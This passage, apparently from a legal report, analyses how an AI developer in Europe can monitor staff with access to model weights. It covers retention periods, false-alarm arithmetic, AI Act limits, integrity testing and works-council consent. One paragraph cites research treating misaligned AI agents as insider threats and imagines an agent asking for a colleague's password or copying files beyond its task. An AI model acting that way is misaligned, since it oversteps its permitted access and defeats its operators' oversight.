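Under the decision, storing e-mail metadata for up to 21 days is normally enough to keep the system running and secure. An employer can store it for longer if it proves that special technical conditions require this. Otherwise, Italian law requires the employer to first get an agreement with the unions or official authorisation.

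DLA Piper expected a private company to pay considerably more than Lombardy did. A year later, Garante Privacy fined the vehicle manufacturer Piaggio €460,000 in its *Provvedimento del 18 giugno 2026* (2026), though Piaggio's conduct was worse than Lombardy's. Piaggio kept backups of employees' e-mail throughout their employment and for five years afterwards, and kept the e-mail logs for six months. After internal complaints about two employees, it searched their mailboxes for messages from up to about two years before the suspicion arose.

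Piaggio had consulted its data protection officer, limited the search with keywords and hired an outside firm to extract the messages. The Garante still ruled against Piaggio because the company should not have had such an archive to search. The Garante also rejected Piaggio's policy that staff should expect no confidentiality on company systems. During the proceedings, Piaggio cut the retention period for e-mail to three months after an employee leaves and for the logs to 21 days.

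### How long to keep each log

The Italian retention periods don't bind a developer in Germany or France, but a company that meets them will find its practice easier to defend there too. A sensible scheme keeps each record for as long as its intended use requires.

The access log for the weights has the best reason to be kept longer, because reviewers need to see who has used their access since the last review to carry out the Code's six-monthly access reviews properly. Six months plus one month to finish the review gives a retention period of seven months, which is within the six months to a year that the CNIL's 2021 recommendation on logging suggests for many security logs.

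Slow theft is harder to detect when logs are kept for only a few months. If a thief stayed within RAND's example quota of one gigabyte a month, a seven-month log would show only seven gigabytes. Keeping detailed logs for the years such a theft would take would be excessive, but the company can keep each account's monthly export total instead. After two years, those totals would show a steady 24 gigabytes, even though the list of individual files had been deleted.

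| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access log for the weights | 7 months | Covers one access review |
| Monthly export total per account | As long as the account has access | Reveals slow copying without listing files |
| EDR records from machines that can reach the weights | Up to 90 days | Lets the team trace an intrusion; as detailed as browsing logs |
| EDR records from other machines | 21 days | Weaker link to the weights |
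| Browsing logs | Up to 90 days, then anonymous | Limit set for Lombardy |
| E-mail metadata | 21 days | Italian threshold |
| False alarms | 30 days with the name, then without | Time to correct the rule that caused them |
| Alarms under investigation | Until the case ends | Copy only the relevant entries |

Some of these figures come from an authority, but the 30 days for false alarms and the 21 days for other machines' EDR records are judgements. A company with good evidence for a different period can use that period instead.

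This scheme would lose some evidence. Ding began uploading files in May 2022, and Google noticed suspicious activity only in December 2023. With a seven-month log, the records of his first year would have been deleted by then. The remaining monthly totals would have shown little, since his documents were small. The loss matters less for weights, because the volume of data transferred is itself the evidence. A developer that disagrees could extend the access log to a year, which would be much easier to justify than keeping a year of everyone's browsing records.

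Monitoring on this scale needs an impact assessment before it starts. Lombardy and the French real estate company had not done one, and the regulators counted this against them.

### Why nearly all alarms are false

Suppose that each person monitored works 220 days a year and has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm on any given working day. Suppose also that there is an average of one hostile act a year for every 1,000 people monitored, and that the system detects 80% of such acts. These figures are invented, but a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1% per person would be respectable for software that assesses behaviour.

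| Per year | 300 people | 115 people |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 66 | about 25 |
| Hostile acts | 0.3 | 0.115 |
| Hostile acts detected | 0.24 | 0.092 |
| False alarms for each true one | 275 | 275 |

The number of people cancels out of the last line, leaving the number of false alarms per person per year (220 × 0.001) divided by the number of detected acts per person per year (0.001 × 0.8). Shortening the access list from 300 people to 115 therefore prevents about 41 false alarms a year but doesn't make any given alarm more likely to be correct.

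If a system like this flags an engineer, the chance that the engineer is a thief is about 0.4%, which is too low for reasonable suspicion. A flag can justify asking the engineer about it or checking whether they had a planned job running that day, but not reading their messages. It falls far short of the standard for covert monitoring in *López Ribalda*. With 115 people monitored, the security team would also wait almost 11 years on average for a true alarm, and after dismissing 275 false alarms, they may well dismiss the true one too.

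The burden of monitoring falls mostly on honest employees. If false alarms were spread randomly, about one in five people on the list would trigger at least one within a year, and about two in three within five years. A company that keeps each alarm in the personnel file would soon have a security record on most of its researchers. In practice, the alarms won't be random, because people with unusual working hours will trigger them repeatedly.

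The ratio of false alarms to true ones depends heavily on the assumed rate of attempted theft. If attempts are ten times as common as assumed, there are about 27 false alarms for each true one, and if they are ten times rarer, there are about 2,750. Nobody has good data on how often people try to steal model weights, so a vendor that promises a particular success rate is guessing at how common attempts are.

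A developer can lower the false-alarm rate, however, by using a narrower alert. One that goes off only when someone sends more than 20 gigabytes from the weights store to an unmanaged device would rarely have an innocent cause. If its daily false-alarm rate were 0.001%, the 115 people would cause one false alarm about every four years. Even if it caught only half of all thefts, there would be between four and five false alarms for each true one. A narrower alert misses more thieves, so the company has to rely more on measures that prevent copying, such as approval by two people.

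The high share of false alarms is also the best argument that monitoring access to the weights file is proportionate, while scoring individual employees for risk is not. The GDPR requires an intrusive measure to be necessary, and a system whose alarms are false 275 times out of 276 contributes little to security. If the company applied the same system to all 3,000 employees, rather than only the 115 who can access the weights, it would produce 660 false alarms a year, or more than 7,000 for each theft of weights it detected.

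The security team can reduce the harm from the remaining false alarms. It can review each alarm by account number and look up the name only if it finds no ordinary explanation, much as the Garante told Lombardy to start with the department. It should also record how many alarms were false, because a rule that has produced only false alarms for two years is hard to defend as necessary.

### The AI Act's own limits

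AI developers may be especially inclined to build their own AI tools for monitoring staff, and the AI Act regulates these tools as well as the developers' models. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine for a breach is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, well above the GDPR's maximum.

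The ban would cover a camera that detects nervous expressions at the server room door, or software that detects stress in an engineer's voice. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, which includes typing rhythm. Software that infers an employee's mood only from the words in their messages therefore falls outside the ban, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR and satisfy the Bărbulescu factors. The exception for safety reasons doesn't cover preventing theft, because the guidelines limit it to protecting life and health.

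The Act's ban mentions only emotions, although its definition of emotion recognition also covers intentions. A developer might therefore argue that the ban does not apply to a tool for detecting hostile intentions. Even if that argument succeeded, the tool would be high-risk under Annex III, which lists the uses of AI that carry stricter duties.

The same annex covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers. A behaviour-scoring tool fits that description. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but a behaviour-scoring tool can't qualify because it profiles people, and systems that do so are never exempt. An access log with fixed rules is generally not an AI system. EDR software may use machine learning, but if its purpose is to find malware, it probably isn't high-risk. Many security products can both detect malware and score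 behaviour, so the developer should check which functions it has switched on.

Article 26 requires employers that use a high-risk system to assign trained people to oversee it, and to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it. Employers must also tell people when they use the system to help make decisions about them. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 86 lets the person demand an explanation of the system's role in it.

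These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Tools already on the market before the duties begin will generally be exempt from them until their design changes significantly. The ban on inferring emotions, the GDPR and national employment law already apply.

From December 2027, employers will also have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless data protection law requires otherwise. A developer that buys a behaviour-scoring tool could then store far more data about its staff, and for longer, than if it simply logged who opened the weights.

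## Training staff and testing their integrity

Appendix 4.4(2) of the Code calls for training on recognising and reporting insider threats. Staff need this training because an access log can show that an engineer copied a file, but not that a stranger had offered money for it. Someone has to notice and report the offer. Appendix 4.5(4) calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check that the measures against insiders work. The Code describes each duty in a single line. In carrying out either one, a developer can break European law if it starts collecting information about employees' private troubles or testing their characters.

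### What the training should cover

The Code doesn't specify who attends the training, how often, or what they learn. It doesn't limit the training to people who work with the weights, and RAND also recommends training other employees. RAND recommends teaching staff to notice when an outsider is trying to recruit them, recognize suspicious behavior, and report it. At higher security levels, staff also learn whom to contact outside the company if the suspect is a senior manager. RAND also recommends telling staff that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, because this may deter some thieves.

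People who recruit insiders rarely reveal whom they work for. According to RAND, they pose as business or academic contacts and fit their story to the target's beliefs. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear from a supposed campaigner with a plan to slow it down. Other recruiters ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose the employee who did it. Training works best if it persuades people to come forward at that point, when little harm has been done.

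RAND's advice on mistakes is inconsistent. RAND recommends blameless reporting of lost devices, but it also suggests warning staff that the company will "aggressively prosecute" tampering with sensitive files, even through negligence. The Code counts accidental leaks as insider threats, so a developer needs staff to admit their mistakes, and a threat of prosecution discourages them from doing so. In Germany, the company also could not fully carry out the threat, because the labour courts limit what employees must pay for ordinary carelessness.

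The training should also cover AI agents, since the Code's definition of insider threats includes models. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which concerns models in government agencies, argues that the risk they pose can be "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff, and that insider programmes have yet to adapt. Employees could learn to report an agent that asks for a colleague's password or copies files its task doesn't need. Unlike a mistaken report about a colleague, a mistaken report about an agent harms nobody.

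### How reliable the warning signs are

The FBI's advice to companies lists taking material home without permission, copying it unnecessarily, and showing interest in matters outside one's job. It also lists odd working hours, unreported foreign contacts, short unexplained trips abroad, unexplained wealth and personal crises. The British list described earlier adds depression, addiction and debt.

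Unnecessary file copying directly involves the company's information, while a personal crisis has no such link to theft. Most large workplaces also have several people going through a personal crisis.

The best evidence for training colleagues is a US Department of Defense figure that RAND quotes. In almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information out, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in it, before the arrest. A report might have helped in those cases. But the figure covers only convicted employees, so it doesn't show how many honest employees behaved the same way. Colleagues may also find behaviour worrying only once they know about the arrest.

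A European developer should teach its staff to report actions that involve model weights or access to them, such as an unexplained request to approve an export, the use of someone else's account, or an attempt to switch off a log.

### What the employer may record

Even with good training, some people will report a colleague's drinking or politics. The GDPR applies as soon as someone writes the report down, and much of this information falls under the strict rules of Article 9. The employer should separate what happened to the weights from everything else:

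| A colleague reports that someone | Security file |
|---|---|
| asked for approval of an export without a ticket | The request, the date and the system |
| received an offer of money for details of a model | The offer and what is known about the person who made it |
| has been drinking since a divorce | Nothing; a manager can offer help |
| has serious debts | Nothing, unless someone has used them to apply pressure |
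| often visits parents in Shanghai | Nothing; if they took a work laptop abroad against the rules, only that |
| thinks the company should stop training larger models | Nothing |

The reporting form can largely limit reports to specific observations by asking what the person saw, when, and which system it concerned, with no box for general impressions. A security officer outside the team should read each report and quickly delete those that don't concern security. The officer must not use reports to identify whistleblowers.

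A manager who offers help may learn about an illness and need to record it, for example to arrange shorter hours. LfD Niedersachsen, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, quotes a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Labour Court required employers to store health data in personnel files with special care and protect it from accidental discovery. The security team has no reason to see that information.

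ProtectUK warns that never acting on misconduct encourages staff to disregard the rules, and that overreacting to accusations risks costly tribunal cases and a disaffected workforce. An innocent engineer questioned about a trip to see family, for example, may develop the kind of grievance that staff are trained to detect.

### The H&M files

In October 2020 Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a fine of €35.3 million against the fashion retailer H&M because managers at its Nuremberg service centre had written down what they learned about their staff. The European Data Protection Board republished the commissioner's account as *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020).

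Since at least 2014, team leaders had held "Welcome Back Talks" with employees returning from holiday or sick leave, even after short absences. In many cases the team leaders recorded holiday experiences, symptoms and diagnoses. Some supervisors also learned about family problems and religious beliefs from casual conversations, and stored part of what they heard. Up to 50 other managers could read some of these notes. The company combined the notes with detailed assessments of employees' work to build profiles, which it used in decisions about their jobs.

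H&M's notes on its employees' private lives came to light in October 2019, when a configuration error made them accessible to the whole company for several hours. The data protection commissioner ordered H&M to freeze the network drive and hand over its contents, about 60 gigabytes of data. H&M apologised, paid the employees considerable compensation and appointed a data protection coordinator. *Not fashionable*, a commentary by the law firm Rödl & Partner, concludes that the company had no legal basis for keeping the files because they were obviously not necessary for employing the people concerned.

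H&M's notes covered largely the same topics as the security agencies' lists. An AI developer that asked team leaders to watch for personal crises and record them would soon hold similar files. The developer could claim a more serious purpose than H&M, which wasn't trying to catch spies, but a diagnosis isn't relevant to theft just because a stolen model would be dangerous.

Such files would also help an attacker. RAND notes that recruitment often begins with a search for vulnerable people who have access, and a developer's list of indebted or depressed engineers would spare a recruiter much of that search. RAND also cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which a group based in China gained access to tens of millions of security clearance forms.

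### Where "integrity testing" comes from

The phrase in Appendix 4.5(4) probably comes from a RAND report that the Code cites as guidance. The report recommends "occasional employee integrity testing" and, like the Code, doesn't define the term. RAND adds only that the predictive reliability of the different approaches is unclear, but that at least some forms of testing have deterred misconduct.

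RAND introduces this test at SL4, the level meant to stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. The Code's third draft used the lower SL3 as its benchmark, and METR's template, which draws on the final Code, still refers to SL3 for several of its risk levels. The final Code seems to have taken one measure from a stricter level without explanation. The outside attackers the Code describes are far weaker than a leading intelligence service, so a signatory has some reason to choose a modest form of testing.

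### Five possible readings

#### Simulated phishing

In a phishing test, a company sends its staff fake malicious emails and sees who clicks. RAND recommends these tests from SL2, to identify and educate employees who don't follow the rules. European law generally allows them if the company announces that it runs them, limits what it records and uses the results for training. The software can show a short lesson to anyone who clicks and give managers only the total for a large group. But phishing tests measure attention more than honesty, so on their own they do little to fulfil a duty to guard against insider threats.

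A fake recruitment message, like those in MITRE's experiment, is a closer test of integrity because it shows whether staff report attempts to recruit them. A developer could send one after training and count the reports without recording who did not report it.

#### Staged requests for access

A tester might pose as a colleague and ask an administrator to skip the second approval, or offer a researcher €50,000 for a copy of the weights. Germany's Federal Labour Court considered a simpler honesty test in 1999 (2 AZR 743/98, summarised in the trade magazine SBZ). A shop had secretly put extra change in a saleswoman's till to see whether she would hand it over. She did not record the surplus, and the shop dismissed her.

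The court accepted the secret test, and the shop didn't need the works council's consent because it had used no technical device. The saleswoman still won, because the shop couldn't prove beyond doubt that it had added the money. A developer can't rely on the exemption for tests without technical devices if its staged request goes through an approval system that logs every step. It should document exactly what the testers did, or a dismissal could fail for lack of proof.

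The judgment predates the GDPR, and German courts have been stricter about secretly watching people. In *Verdachtskündigung* (2003), the Federal Labour Court treated covert video surveillance as an intrusion on the employee's personality right. It allowed the footage as evidence only if the employer had a concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious misconduct and milder means would not have worked. In *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2017), a case involving a detective, it held that covert surveillance can be lawful to investigate a concrete suspicion based on facts.

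A single staged request is much less intrusive than days of surveillance, so a short test that treats everyone in the same role alike is probably lawful in Germany. A fake bribe is much harder to defend because it puts pressure on someone who isn't under suspicion. If they waver, the company can't tell whether they would ever have looked for a buyer themselves.

France adds its own rules. Under French Business Law's *Article L1222-2 of the French Labour Code*, questions to employees, like those to applicants, must concern their professional abilities. French Business Law's *Article L1222-3 of the French Labour Code* requires employers to tell employees about assessment methods in advance, keep the results confidential and use only methods relevant to the purpose.

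Secretly testing a named engineer would breach the duty to give notice. A company in Paris can instead announce that it will stage access requests during the coming year, without giving dates. If it records only whether the approval system worked, it could argue that it isn't assessing employees and so doesn't have to give notice, but making the announcement is easy and avoids the dispute.

#### Decoy files

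RAND suggests placing a decoy, a fake copy of the model weights, on a poorly secured server that no employee is allowed to access, with an alert if anyone opens the file. Many experts doubt that decoys work. Decoys are among the easier options legally because they produce data only about accounts that access the file. The company should tell staff that it uses decoys, but it needn't say where they are.

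Decoy files need careful placement. A decoy called "executive salaries" on a shared drive would attract curious but honest people and test whether they can resist temptation. An AI agent searching for data might also open it, so the security team should check which account opened the file before suspecting anyone.

#### Questionnaires

Integrity questionnaires ask about attitudes to theft and rules, or try to infer honesty from personality. In France, Article L1222-2 makes them difficult to use. Gereso's *Le respect par l'employeur de la vie personnelle du salarié*, a handbook on employment law, stresses in its chapter on applicants that an assessment must concern professional, not personal, abilities. Finnish law allows personality tests only with the employee's consent, and the employer must ensure that the methods are reliable. RAND's doubts about predictive reliability are a problem in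 every country, because the GDPR requires the processing to be necessary. A spy can also give the expected answers.

A quiz on the rules, such as how to report a suspicious request, is lawful if staff know about it in advance, but it tests what they learned in training rather than their integrity.

#### Polygraphs

A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while someone answers questions. European countries mostly keep it out of the workplace through general privacy and employment rules rather than laws specifically about polygraphs. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1998 that polygraph results are entirely unsuitable as evidence in criminal trials, which makes it hard for an employer to argue that the test is necessary. Consent is a weak justification because an engineer who refused would look guilty. In France, it would also be hard to show that the test meets the relevance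 condition in Article L1222-3.

American developers have little reason to miss it, because US federal law has barred most private employers from using polygraphs since 1988.

### Testing the safeguards instead of the person

Appendix 4.5(4) requires "validation of insider threat security mitigations". A company can validate these by giving testers the access of a typical insider and seeing whether its safeguards stop them. RAND recommends a similar test at SL3, in which an outside team receives employee credentials. At SL4, it also recommends having people and software try to get information out of the environment that holds the weights.

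The hypothetical developer with 115 people on its access list could run such a test twice a year. The testers receive a researcher's account and a 100-gigabyte dummy file that the systems treat as weights. They try to copy the file to a private laptop, then try to send it out in small pieces. They also ask an on-call engineer for emergency access at night and ask approvers to sign a vague export request. The company records whether each alert went off, how long the security team took to respond and how many requests staff approved.

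The developer does not need to keep the names of those who approved a request. If several approvers sign a vague request, the developer should change the form or the training. It has reason to look at an individual only if that person does something the test didn't ask for, such as keeping a copy of the dummy file. A test aimed at individuals looks different. In a report on test purchases in Munich in January 2013, reproduced in a judgment of the Bavarian labour courts (Arbeitsgerichtsbarkeit Bayern), the testers noted a saleswoman's sex, approximate age and height, build, hair and glasses alongside what she did with the money.

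The results need careful interpretation because there are few tests. If staff refuse all ten staged requests, the share of such requests they would approve could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even after 30 refusals and no approvals, it could be almost 10%. Combining results from several rounds gives a more precise estimate, as long as the procedure hasn't changed.

There is a good argument against this reading. "Personnel integrity testing" most naturally means testing the integrity of personnel. Appendix 4.5(2) already requires red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, for network and physical access, so point (4) would add little if it meant the same thing. RAND's remark about deterring misconduct also suggests tests of people. The most dangerous insider may be someone who is allowed to copy the weights and so never has to defeat a safeguard.

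The staged requests partly address this, because they test whether people follow the rules under pressure, which network red-teaming does not necessarily do. For the few employees who are allowed to make copies, the company can test whether the second approver would notice a copy made without good reason. A test of character would probably not expose a trained spy either, since the spy would expect it. The company may lose some deterrence, but announcing the tests should preserve part of it.

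Given the wording, the AI Office may not accept this reading. A signatory can describe the exercise and its results in its Model Report as an alternative under Measure 6.2, so that its compliance doesn't depend on what "integrity" means.

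## Reaching agreement with the works council

A German developer whose employees have elected a works council needs the council's consent before it switches on its access log, even if it has a legal basis for the log, a finished impact assessment and a clear notice to staff. Dutch law is similar. French law only requires the company to consult staff representatives, and Austrian law requires consent for the more intrusive controls.

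### What needs consent in Germany

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act (*Betriebsverfassungsgesetz*) gives the works council co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Since the 1970s, the Federal Labour Court has applied this to any device objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever its purpose, as Hornung and Lurtz (2018) explain in their key points for a works agreement. In *Mitbestimmung bei Einrichtung und Betrieb einer Facebookseite* (2016), the court counted a company's Facebook page as such a device because visitors could post comments about employees' behaviour and performance.

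EDR software needs the works council's consent even if the company bought it to catch outside hackers. An online form for reporting a colleague's suspicious behaviour probably needs it too, since it stores what other people write about an employee.

| Measure | German council's right |
|---|---|
| Access log, copying alerts, EDR, scanning of outgoing files | Consent, section 87(1) no. 6 |
| Staged requests through an approval system that logs each step | Consent, section 87(1) no. 6 |
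| Standard procedure for reporting colleagues | Consent, section 87(1) no. 1, on rules of conduct at work |
| Vetting questionnaire, or a fixed list of interview questions | Consent, section 94 |
| General criteria for hiring people into posts with direct access | Consent, section 95 |
| Giving fewer people access to the weights | Usually none, though the log of permissions needs consent |
| Matching names against sanctions lists | None |

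The council can negotiate over which machines the software covers, what it records and who reads the results. Section 87 gives the council no say where a statute already settles the matter. A signatory might argue that Article 55 of the AI Act settles it, but that argument fails for much the same reason as it did for vetting, because Article 55 leaves the choice of tools to the company.

Keeping the log on a server in California doesn't avoid co-determination either. In 2004 the Federal Labour Court upheld a works council's right of co-determination in a case where an employer sent staff to work for a customer and they had to use the customer's fingerprint scanner. A German subsidiary that has its engineers work on its parent's monitored systems is in a similar position.

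The council's right covers monitoring but not data protection as such. The regional labour court of Hesse decided this in December 2024, according to the law firm CMS in *EuGH*. The council therefore can't insist on approving the impact assessment, but a company that refuses to share the assessment will probably have a harder negotiation.

Works agreements don't bind senior executives (*leitende Angestellte*), because the council doesn't represent them. The company therefore needs separate rules for any executives who have access to the weights. It can copy the agreement's limits, since the GDPR also protects executives.

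### Why sanctions screening is different

In 2012 a German company began comparing its employees' names with two EU terrorism lists every month when it paid wages. If the software found a full or partial match, the personnel department checked it by hand. If the first and last names matched completely, the company stopped the wages and informed the authorities. The general works council, which represented staff at both of the company's sites, claimed a right of co-determination over the screening.

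The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) rejected the claim in *Mitbestimmung bei automatisiertem Namensabgleich* (2017). It accepted that the software produced new information about employees, so it was more than an aid to a human check. But the information showed only whether a name matched one on a list. The court defined conduct as something a person deliberately does or omits, and a match does not reveal any such act or omission. The court considered it irrelevant that a match could lead to further inquiries that might reveal conduct.

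A developer can therefore run the sanctions check described earlier without the council's consent. The ruling doesn't cover software that combines names with logins, travel or online posts, because that software would be processing information about conduct. Comparing only names with American lists probably doesn't need the council's consent, but it still needs a justification under the GDPR.

Some companies have made agreements on screening anyway. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation with close ties to the German trade unions, evaluates five of them in *Mitarbeiter-Screening*, which predates the ruling. According to the foundation, the agreements' aims include preventing hasty suspicion and helping wrongly suspected people clear their names. A voluntary clause on false matches would be a small burden for a developer.

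### When the two sides in Germany can't agree

Either side can take a dispute under section 87 to a conciliation board (*Einigungsstelle*). The company and the council each appoint the same number of members, and together they choose a neutral chair, often a labour court judge. If they can't agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The court should decide within two weeks and must do so within four, though the losing side can appeal. The chair has the deciding vote if the other members remain split, and the board's decision takes the place of an agreement between the two sides. The company pays for the proceedings.

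The council can therefore delay and change a monitoring tool, but it can't block a reasonable one forever. There are also limits on what the council or the board can approve. In *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), the Federal Labour Court considered an agreement on "workload statistics", under which a technical system permanently recorded, stored and evaluated employees' individual work steps throughout their working hours. The court classed this as a serious intrusion. A tool that tracks and scores researchers' behaviour all day would face the same objection, even if the council had agreed to it.

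A company that installs the tool before negotiating takes a considerable risk, because the council can ask the labour court to order it to stop using the tool, if necessary through an urgent interim order. *Fall 4*, a teaching case for law students from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, works through a claim of this kind. The council's right applies even when the matter is urgent, such as when a launch date is close, except in a genuine emergency.

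An employer needs the works council's consent even when it has a good reason for monitoring. During the pandemic in 2020, a company in Germany used camera images to check whether its staff were keeping a safe distance, and sent the files abroad to be anonymised. According to *Germany*, from the employers' organisation IOE, a labour court found that this violated the council's co-determination rights and that the transfer abroad breached the company's existing agreement. A developer that sends alerts from Munich to a security team in San Francisco should make sure its agreement allows this.

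### The Netherlands, France and Austria

In the Netherlands, Article 27 of the Works Councils Act (*Wet op de ondernemingsraden*) requires the company to get the council's consent for rules on systems that are aimed at, or suitable for, monitoring employees' attendance, behaviour or performance. German courts have interpreted their own statute to cover systems that are merely suitable for monitoring, though its text does not say so. Article 27 also covers rules on handling staff data and on appointments, so a general policy of requiring a certificate of conduct (VOG) probably needs consent as well.

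If the council refuses, the company can ask the subdistrict court for permission. The court grants it if the refusal is unreasonable or if the company has compelling organisational, economic or social reasons. If the company goes ahead without approval from the council or the court, the council has one month to declare the decision void.

Under Article L2312-38 of the French Labour Code, the company must inform and consult the social and economic committee (*comité social et économique*) before it decides to introduce any means of monitoring employees' activity. For recruitment methods, it only has to inform the committee. The committee normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If it gives no opinion in that time, the law treats its opinion as negative. The company may go ahead despite a negative opinion, but only after the consultation ends.

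In February 2025 a judge in Nanterre suspended a company's rollout of several AI tools because the company had started using them before it finished consulting its works council. The company called this a pilot phase, but the judge considered it a first stage of implementation. An AI developer in Paris could receive the same order if it tests EDR on 20 engineers while its works council is still deliberating, although the tools in the Nanterre case were not security tools.

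In Austria, controls that touch on human dignity require the works council's consent, and those that infringe it are unlawful, according to Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*. Eurofound's *Austria* (2023), an entry in its database of employment laws, likewise states that using a system that touches on human dignity without a works agreement is illegal.

No conciliation board can replace this consent, so an Austrian council can veto the most intrusive tools, while a German council cannot. A log that records only access to the weights might not touch on human dignity. It could instead fall under section 96a of the Labour Constitution Act, which covers systems that process staff data and allows a board to replace the council's consent.

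### Workplaces without a council

The rules for workplaces without a council vary by country:

| Country | Staff needed for these rights | Monitoring where no council exists |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5 permanent employees with a vote | The employer decides, within the GDPR and employment law |
| Netherlands | 50 | The employer decides, within the same limits |
| France | 50; a committee with fewer powers from 11 | The employer must still tell each employee in advance |
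| Austria | 5 | Controls that touch on human dignity need each employee's consent |

In Germany, a company without a works council can introduce monitoring tools much faster. That advantage may not last, because employees can elect a council at any time. Section 87 covers the use of a device as well as its introduction, so a new council can demand negotiations about software that is already running. A young laboratory would therefore do well to write its monitoring policy on the assumption that a council will read it.

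In Austria, an employer without a works council can be at a disadvantage, because it has to ask every engineer separately for consent, and one refusal leaves a gap in the monitoring. An individual employee's consent is also a weak legal basis under the GDPR, for the reasons given earlier.

### Whether a works agreement can serve as a legal basis

German companies have often treated a works agreement under Article 88 of the GDPR as a separate legal basis for processing employee data. A later dispute over personnel software showed that such an agreement can add little to what the GDPR already permits.

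*8 AZR 209/21 (A)* (2022), the Federal Labour Court's order referring the case to the CJEU, describes a claimant who had worked for his employer or its predecessor since 1984, most recently as a programmer, and chaired its works council. In 2017 the employer's corporate group decided to introduce Workday, a cloud-based system for managing personnel. To fill it, the employer copied employee data to a server belonging to the parent company in the United States.

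The company and the council had signed an interim agreement for the test phase. It listed the data the company could transfer, such as names, start dates, places of work and work telephone numbers. The claimant complained that the company had also sent his private contact details, salary, tax and national insurance numbers, nationality and marital status.

In *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23, 2024), the CJEU held that data processing under a works agreement must satisfy the GDPR's general rules, including the requirement of necessity, and not just the safeguards in Article 88. Although a works council had signed the company's agreement, national courts must be able to review in full whether the processing is necessary and must disregard any clause that fails that review. The judges accepted that employers and councils are "generally well placed" to assess what a workplace needs, but said they must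 not make compromises for economic or practical reasons that undermine the protection of employees.

The case then returned to Germany, where the Federal Labour Court ruled on 8 May 2025. According to its *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the court accepted that a company may sometimes test software with real employee data if dummy data would not be enough. But this agreement contained an exhaustive list of the data that could be sent, and the court held that sending anything beyond such a list can't normally count as necessary. The claimant had lost control of his data, which was enough for compensation.

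He had asked for €3,000, heise online reported in *Too much data in the cloud*, but he received €200. Because he won only a fifteenth of his claim, he had to pay 14/15 of the costs of the two appeals and all the costs of the first trial, according to the operative part of the judgment, *8 AZR 209/21*. If a developer made the same mistake with all 115 people on its access list and each won €200, it would owe €23,000. A fine from a data protection authority is the more serious financial risk.

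A works agreement can specify how a company processes data that the GDPR already allows it to process, but it can't make unnecessary processing lawful. The company should be able to justify its access log under legitimate interests alone and treat the agreement as a further limit. This restriction on works agreements matters most for criminal records. Article 9 of the GDPR, on sensitive data, expressly mentions collective agreements as a possible source of authorisation, but Article 10, on criminal convictions, does not. An employer would therefore be unwise to rely on a works agreement to fill the gap in German law on convictions.

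### The clauses of a workable agreement

The invented developer needs an agreement for the staff in Munich who can reach the weights. Here is possible wording for the access log and the copying alerts, the least intrusive of the monitoring designs compared earlier:

| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The company uses the log and the alerts only to detect and investigate unauthorised copying or alteration of unreleased model weights. |
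| Data fields | The log records the account number, device, file, time, amount of data and destination. This list is exhaustive. |
| Who sees alerts | Three named security officers in Munich see all alerts. The night team in San Francisco sees account numbers but not names. |
| Revealing a name | An officer may look up a name only after finding no ordinary explanation for the alert, and only together with a colleague from the legal department. |
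| Retention | The company deletes log entries after seven months. It removes the name from a false alarm after 30 days. It keeps monthly export totals for each account while that account has access. |
| Performance | Nobody may use the data to assess working hours, speed or quality of work. |
| False suspicion | If an alert proves unfounded, the company tells the employee and everyone who learned the employee's name. |
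| Changes | New systems and data fields need the council's written consent. The council decides on urgent requests within five working days. A change approved this way ends after four weeks unless both sides extend it. |
| Review | Both sides meet every six months. The company reports the number of alerts, false alarms and names revealed. |

An exhaustive list of log fields protects staff, but it also limits what the security team can record. After the Workday judgment, an engineer who adds a seventh field without asking has probably made the processing unlawful. The agreement has a clause on urgent changes because attackers can change their methods before the council next meets.

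The company shouldn't put its alarm thresholds in the agreement. German law requires it to make the text available to staff, so a thief who read that the limit was 20 gigabytes could copy 19 without setting off an alarm. The company can keep the thresholds in a separate document and let council members inspect it. Members must not disclose trade secrets that the company has expressly marked as confidential.

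EDR needs its own agreement because it records much more than access to the weights and covers many more people. A combined agreement would delay the simple tool until the company and the council had settled the difficult one. The EDR agreement could also ban private use of machines that can reach the weights. NPSA's guide to monitoring staff in Germany recommends that employers prohibit private use of work internet and e-mail in most cases, and make sure that staff observe the ban. Such a ban reduces the private data the software records, but employees still have a right to privacy.

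The ban on assessing performance shouldn't prevent the company from using the log against someone who has copied the weights. If the company wants to dismiss that person, it must first hear the council, a separate duty that this agreement can't remove.

Before relying on the signed text, the company should ask for the minutes of the meeting at which the council approved it. In *1 AZR 233/21* (2022), the Federal Labour Court held that a chair who signs without a council resolution doesn't bind the council, even if the employer believed the chair had authority. The council must provide evidence of its resolution if the employer asks promptly.

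Either side can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice. In matters that require co-determination, the agreement's rules continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them, so the company doesn't have to switch off the log when the council gives notice.

### A calendar for an invented launch

Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a signatory must confirm its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the computing threshold. The developer may know this before training begins, so the four-week deadline can pass long before release.

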